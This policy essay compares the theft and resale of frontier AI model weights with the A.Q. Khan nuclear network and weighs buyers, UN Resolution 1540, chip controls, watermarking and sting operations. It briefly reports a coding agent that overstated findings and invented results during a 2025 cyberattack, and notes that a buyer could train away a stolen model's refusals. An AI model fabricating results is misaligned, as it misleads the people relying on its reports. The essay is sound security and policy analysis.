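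Open developers may also hold abilities back on purpose. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, disagrees. He points out that his company used an open model to defend itself during an attack, and he thinks such defences can stop many more. Governments have done little so far to settle the argument. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not cover open ones.

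If the critics of open release prevailed, fewer people would have free access to dangerous abilities, but a stolen copy would be worth more because it would have no free substitute. The same would happen if Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models, stopped publishing them. Resale by insiders would then be a more serious problem than it is now, so limits on open release would need to come with better protection of closed weights. The risk of resale doesn't justify publishing dangerous models, because that would make them available to everyone rather than to the few people who could buy a stolen copy.

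Theft could also narrow the gap. If a state's companies distilled a stolen model and published the results, much of the model's ability would spread within months, and an insider would have little left to sell.

### Which governments might buy

Khan's customers were governments because only a government could use a centrifuge plant. Much smaller buyers can use an AI model that runs on one or two machines, as can governments that could never have afforded Libya's order.

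Some governments have a new reason to want a copy of a leading model that nobody can switch off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Almost none of them could train a comparable model, since the cost of the leading models grows two to three and a half times a year and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power.

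Woodward and Rogoyski advise such governments to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve. Most would find that safer than buying stolen weights from a foreign official, which could bring American sanctions and anger the state he stole them from. The more likely buyers are governments already under sanctions, as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea have all been. They have less to lose, and American companies will not sell to them. But they can also download open models, so they too would pay only for what those models lack.

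Judging by the current trade in stolen accounts, ordinary criminals seem content with cheap access to hosted models. A broker might buy weights to resell to several of these customers, and the original seller might never learn who they were.

### Groups that want mass casualties

*Superintelligence Strategy* holds that terrorists and other hostile groups are far more likely than others to create biological weapons if advanced weights become public. This assertion about motive is plausible, because most governments fear retaliation and an epidemic they could not control. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers already have an advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. None of this shows whether such a group would buy a stolen model.

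Such a group lacks expertise, and a capable model could supply some. Al-Qaeda consulted Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired Pakistani scientist who could not give it a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. The developer of a leading model could not monitor questions put to a private copy, and the buyer could train away the model's refusals. The copy would also cost far less than anything Khan sold to Libya.

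A group would have mostly practical reasons not to buy. Open models already offer privacy, and their safeguards are weak. AISI's testers found that these safeguards did little to stop them. Before paying, the group would need to know that the stolen model was much better at what it needed, which is hard to judge without experts. AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking, so open models' lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the published figures. The group would also have to trust a stranger from a foreign intelligence service, and police and spies have good reason to pose as one.

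People using a model still need materials and must do the practical work, and novices may not notice its mistakes. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. The model overstated what it had found and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Professional hackers could do that, but a beginner with a dangerous biological project might not recognise the errors, much as Libya could not tell which parts of its plant were missing.

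The seller has reasons to refuse as well. Khan could tell himself that a centrifuge in Libya would never hurt anyone in Pakistan. An official who sold a model to people planning an epidemic would put his own family at risk, and his government would treat him as a traitor if investigators traced the attack to his copy. Most sellers who thought about it would probably refuse such a buyer.

Stolen weights can pass through several owners. Libya could not easily have resold a half-built centrifuge plant, but any buyer of weights can resell them the next day. An official might sell to a broker, the broker to a friendly government, and an employee of that government to a group that no earlier seller would have dealt with. Each owner who keeps the model also has employees who could copy it. A terrorist group seems more likely to get stolen weights through resale by a buyer than directly from the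 original insider. Resale would take longer, though, and open models would be catching up in the meantime.

The chances of these steps multiply. If each of the five had an even chance (an insider copies the weights, finds a buyer and delivers them, and the buyer can run the model and wants mass harm), only about one theft in 32 would complete them all. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has the data to estimate the separate chances. They are also not independent, since an insider careless enough to copy the files may also be careless about whom he sells to. Repeated sales would raise the overall chance, because only one of the buyers has to want mass harm. The last step deserves the lowest odds of the five. Those odds depend directly on the gap between open and closed models, since a group with a good free model has less reason to look for a stolen one.

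### How much one case can show

The evidence from nuclear programmes comes largely from one case, that of A.Q. Khan. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and gave them up. Of these ten, only Pakistan is known to have had an insider who built a business selling the technology to other governments. The Soviet Union copied its first bomb, tested in 1949, from American plans that its spies had obtained, and no private sale of those plans has come to light. Thousands of scientists and officials in these programmes had secrets worth money, and hardly any are known to have sold them.

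Like Khan, Iraq's mainly German helpers passed on Urenco's technology, but they came from Urenco's suppliers and had no connection with a state that had stolen it.

The many insiders who never sold are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them had only a small part of the technology and a buyer would have needed the rest. An administrator who can read a model's full weights file has the whole technology. The closest comparison may be Williams and others who handle hacking tools, whose record is short and includes several leaks.

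The trade in centrifuges could also have been larger than the known cases. A dealer who sold only drawings might have escaped notice, and nobody has identified the network's suspected fourth customer. Sales of weights would be harder to detect, because even a large trade would involve no physical shipments. Little public work deals with this problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry and government to rank the most important tasks in AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, and none of the top ten tasks concerns a copy that a state has already stolen.

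Iran's purchases came to light in 2003, about eight years after the last known shipment of parts, because an inspector recognised the machines at Natanz. If a buyer ran a stolen model in private, an inspector would have nothing to recognise.

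## Which measures taken after the Khan case could work for AI weights

After 2003, governments tightened the rules on the kinds of goods Khan had sold and on the countries he had shipped them through. Weights can be sent electronically, so rules on cargo would help mainly with the chips that a buyer needs. Laws that require each state to control its own people would be easier to apply to weights, but they depend on governments that may be hiding what their people could sell.

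### Resolution 1540: a duty on every state

On 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council tried to close the legal gaps he had used. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* obliges every UN member to prohibit private persons from making, acquiring or passing on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also account for and guard related materials, and control brokers, transit, re-export, financing and the end users of exports. The resolution is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a paper from the Asia-Pacific policy network APLN, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, by contrast, are only guidelines.

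The resolution also bound Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had a seat on the Council that year and voted in favour. The text covers any seller "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That describes Khan if he acted alone, and probably also if a general privately approved a sale, since such approval is hardly lawful authority. It would not cover a sale the government had ordered.

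The resolution's record is mixed. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), 185 of the 193 UN members had sent in a first report on their laws by March 2026, although the Council had asked for these reports by October 2004. The committee that oversees the work then had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

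Countries' reports also contain little about enforcement. The resolution does not require sanctions or any other enforcement mechanism, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Its advocates describe it as a way to raise standards rather than to assign blame, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Countries report an average of more than 145 measures each, yet Shirazyan judged the system's performance weak in *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, a study based on 52 interviews. Few rules cover the lawyers and accountants who help arrange deals, and North Korea uses them to hide its trade, according to a commentary cited in the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years*. In 2026 several Council members blamed uneven capacity and a shortage of technical help in developing countries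 (*1540er*, the newsletter of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA).

The resolution does not mention model weights, but its definition of "related materials" could cover them. The definition includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state listed the weights of a model able to help with biological weapons, it could treat them as covered, but this would not bind states that left them off their own lists. In January 2025 the United States published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

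One great advantage of a new resolution on weights is that a government could obey it without admitting a theft. A law against copying advanced weights without permission would apply to an official who sold a model, whether it was stolen or developed at home. Pakistan likewise voted for Resolution 1540 while insisting that the state had done nothing wrong. The law would need an exception for developers who publish their own weights, as many Chinese companies do. China, Russia and the United States could each veto the resolution, so the states most able to steal a model would have to agree to it.

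### Seizing cargo and controlling exports

The Proliferation Security Initiative, the 2003 agreement to stop suspect cargoes, has no organisation or budget of its own, and each member acts under its own national law. Eleven countries formed the core group in 2007, and more than 60 others had expressed support, according to Breivik and Toft. Its best-known success, the seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China in 2003, showed how much it depends on intelligence. The searchers took the five containers they knew about. Many centrifuge parts made in Turkey stayed on the ship and went on to Libya, Albright and Hinderstein report.

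In May 2004 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to adopt a "catch-all" rule in their export laws. It lets officials block a sale of goods that are not on any control list if they suspect the goods are for a nuclear weapons programme. This addressed one of Khan's main methods, buying ordinary industrial parts. But the rule helps only if officials check the exports. South Africa and Turkey already belonged to the group when workshops there were making equipment for Libya, which let those workshops import from other members with almost no checks. Members told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, and they did not routinely tell the IAEA even about the refusals.

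Laws against middlemen can work if the middleman travels to a country that will arrest him. Asher Karni, an Israeli arms dealer based in South Africa, bought American components that could be used in nuclear weapons and missiles. He imported them as spare parts for medical equipment and sent them on to Pakistan through Dubai. American authorities arrested him when he came to the United States on holiday, and he pleaded guilty to five charges. His accomplices had not faced trial by early 2007.

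Chips are the closest thing to cargo in AI. American chip export controls are meant to hold back Chinese companies, which need many thousands of chips to train a leading model. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model may need just a machine or two, and the controls could easily miss so small a purchase. A catch-all rule would work better against this buyer, since a chip dealer or data centre could refuse an unexplained order. Sellers would also need to tell each other about refused orders, or the buyer would go to another seller.

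Companies that rent out chips usually can't see which model a customer is running, and many customers would object if they could. Developers want to protect their weights with "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This could hide a developer's weights from a dishonest technician, but a terrorist group renting the same chips could also use it to hide a stolen model from the data centre. Chip controls are therefore more likely to make running a stolen model expensive and risky than to prevent it.

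### Pakistan's reforms and the inspection of 2026

Pakistan was better placed than any customs service to prevent another Khan, because it could change how it ran its laboratories. In 2000 Musharraf's government created a National Command Authority over the weapons programme, with a military staff called the Strategic Plans Division. The division later took charge of security at the laboratories, including KRL, where the guards had reported to Khan. It also began to screen people in sensitive posts. In September 2004 parliament made unlicensed exports of nuclear or biological weapons technology punishable by up to fourteen years in prison, including exports by Pakistanis abroad.

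Pakistan's earlier export rules, issued after its 1998 nuclear tests, had been much weaker. They exempted the Ministry of Defence and did not mention enriched uranium or plutonium. Albright and Hinderstein argued in 2005 that Pakistan had taken steps on paper but avoided the hard part, which was enforcing them and prosecuting the Pakistanis who had worked for Khan. Pakistan never prosecuted them. In December 2006 the European Union was still worried enough about Pakistan's controls to send a delegation to Islamabad.

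No comparable sale by a Pakistani insider has come to light since 2004. The reforms probably helped, since they put people who did not work for the laboratory heads in charge of checking the laboratories. But Iran's 1987 purchase stayed hidden for sixteen years, and foreign inspectors still can't enter Pakistan's weapons sites.

The IAEA examined nuclear security in Pakistan for the first time in 2026, when a seven-member team visited from 28 September to 9 October at the government's request. Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026) reports that the team concluded Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" for protecting material and facilities, and that the site it visited was applying the rules properly. That site was the country's first nuclear power plant, in Karachi, which closed permanently in 2021. ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez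 la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) notes that the team also made recommendations, which the IAEA has not published.

Rakesh Sood, a former Indian envoy on disarmament, told NDTV that Pakistan "needs such certificates for reasons that are well known". He comes from a rival country, but the mission was limited to civilian nuclear security and did not include the weapons sites. Staff of the Strategic Plans Division, a military body, attended a preparatory workshop in 2024, according to PNRA, Pakistan's nuclear regulator, so the division had some contact with the process. The mission also dealt with keeping out thieves and saboteurs. Khan did not need to break in, because he ran the laboratory and could order its goods shipped.

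A state that had stolen a model could apply Pakistan's reforms more easily than Pakistan did. It could make one office responsible for every copy of the weights and log every time somebody reads the file, which was impossible with the paper drawings at Kahuta. The office would have to be independent of the people using the model. Outsiders could no more check the office than the IAEA can check Kahuta.

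### Protecting weights before anyone steals them

Most of the nuclear measures took effect only after Khan had copied the designs. Stopping the theft prevents every later sale, whatever the thief's government would have done.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than twenty specialists in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Their priorities include confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights. In principle, staff and customers could send questions to such a module and get answers, but nobody could copy the file out. An intruder could still train a similar model on the answers, but that would take a great many questions, which the developer might notice. The paper presents the module as a proposal that has yet to be designed and built. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which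 is more of a reason for caution about their proposals for testing and audits than about the hardware.

They also want governments to help developers vet and monitor employees with sensitive access, since ordinary commercial checks are not designed to find spies. Vetting alone would probably not be enough, judging by the two best-known insiders in this history. A better check in 1972 might have found nothing against Khan, and Peter Williams, who sold his employer's hacking tools, had come from an intelligence agency. Monitoring both men after they joined would have had a better chance of stopping them, and removing their ability to copy the files would have been more likely still to work.

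Protecting weights at the developer slows research, but it is the most promising measure because it does not require any foreign government's cooperation. It is also the furthest from adequate, since security assessments in late 2026 put the leading American companies at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale.

### Marks that identify a copy

Inspectors traced Iran's centrifuges by their design and by the uranium particles on them. A developer could try to make its weights traceable too. It could change the numbers in each copy slightly, in a pattern that does not affect the answers, and record which copy went where. It could also train the model to give an odd reply to a secret question, so that an investigator could identify the model without seeing the file.

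Such marks would probably work best for settling where a model came from. If a broker offered a model for sale, the developer could prove that it was the stolen one, and perhaps which of the developer's systems it came from. The mark could not identify the official who sold it, because every copy made after the theft would carry the same mark. Only the state that stole the model could give each of its employees a distinguishable copy, and two employees could then compare their copies to find the differences and obscure them.

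Buyers could damage a mark too, sometimes without trying. Training a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests also changes many of its weights. A mark spread through the whole file might survive this, but a developer could not rely on it. The larger weakness is that investigators need a copy of the model, or at least a way to query it, and a buyer who ran it in private would give them neither.

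### Agents among the brokers

Human sources inside Khan's network did more to expose him than any export rule, and they would also work well against the sale of stolen weights. Intelligence officers could pose as brokers, much as the CIA set up companies that posed as suppliers of nuclear equipment. Rumours of fake brokers would be enough to deter some sellers, just as fear of a trap made Iraq cautious in 1990.

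Governments can also punish real brokers. The American sanctions on Operation Zero, which bought Williams's hacking tools, rested partly on a law against stealing trade secrets. An American company's weights would probably count as a trade secret, so the same law could apply to a broker who dealt in them. Sanctions do little to a firm that keeps its money in Russia and sells to Russian customers, although they may deter banks and foreign suppliers from dealing with it.

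Sellers are also vulnerable to informers. Breivik and Toft thought Iran's and Libya's disclosures would make later sellers hesitate, because they showed that customers could not be relied on to keep their suppliers' secrets. Prosecutors could add to this fear by promising leniency to buyers who name the seller. South African prosecutors reached Gerhard Wisser in much this way, through Johan Meyer.

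Agencies would have to act much faster than they did against Khan. Waiting did little harm while Libya could not use its hardware, but a competent buyer of weights could copy them the day they arrived and run them soon afterwards. Agencies would therefore need to stop a sale before delivery, with less evidence, even if that meant losing track of the seller's other customers. They would also have to seize the computers of everyone involved at about the same time. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early publicity about the BBC China gave some of Khan's associates time to destroy evidence. Similar publicity about a sale of weights would give the people involved time to hide copies.

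### A thief that denies having the model

Only the government that stole a model can monitor the officials who handle it, and that government will deny having the model. Pakistan denied approving Khan's sales, but after its 1998 nuclear tests it did not hide its bomb or its enrichment plant. Washington could therefore discuss the security of Pakistan's laboratories with its government, and the IAEA could ask for centrifuge parts. A state accused of stealing weights would refuse to discuss their security, because promising to guard them would mean admitting the theft.

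A state that stole model weights might still guard them for its own reasons, probably mainly because it will want to steal the next model. A stolen model can lose much of its advantage within months, so the thieves' way in is worth more than any single file. If a copy turned up with a broker, the developer would learn of the theft and look for the security hole. Pakistan had no such worry, because it took Urenco's designs once and could use them for decades.

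What the buyer did with the model could also harm the state whose official sold it, since an epidemic or a wave of hacking could spread there. A government can punish the seller without admitting what he sold. An authoritarian state, for example, can try him in secret or convict him of corruption.

These reasons are strongest in the intelligence service that carried out the theft. They are weaker in a company or military laboratory that receives a copy to distil or adapt, because its staff did not take the risk and may not know where the model came from. Secrecy makes this worse, as it did in Pakistan under Zia, because a state hiding a theft cannot tell its ordinary auditors that the file exists.

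Other governments could give a state that steals weights more reason to guard them. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for instance with sanctions, and announce the policy in general terms while keeping the details classified. They say that no American office has this task. They also note that the government can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove in public. The policy could add a heavier penalty if stolen weights reached a third party, whether or not the thief's government had approved the sale. That government would then face consequences for its officials' greed, as Pakistan largely did not. China is a more important trading partner for the United States than Pakistan was, so Beijing might reasonably doubt such a threat.

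A penalty that ignores fault also gives a government a reason to conceal a leak. If a Chinese official sold a stolen American model and his superiors found out, they would have to either keep quiet or tell Washington about a theft they had denied. Promising lighter treatment for an early warning would help only if they could give the warning in private. In September 2026 Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either side could use such a channel to report that a dangerous model was for sale and who was selling it, without saying how the seller's country had obtained it.

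One government could privately warn another that an official is selling model weights, as CIA director George Tenet warned Musharraf about Khan in 2003. Tenet blamed Khan and left the state free to claim that it had known nothing, but Pakistan still took four months to detain Khan. An official with a copy of a model could sell it to a dozen buyers in that time, so a private warning would be useful only if the government that received it acted within days.
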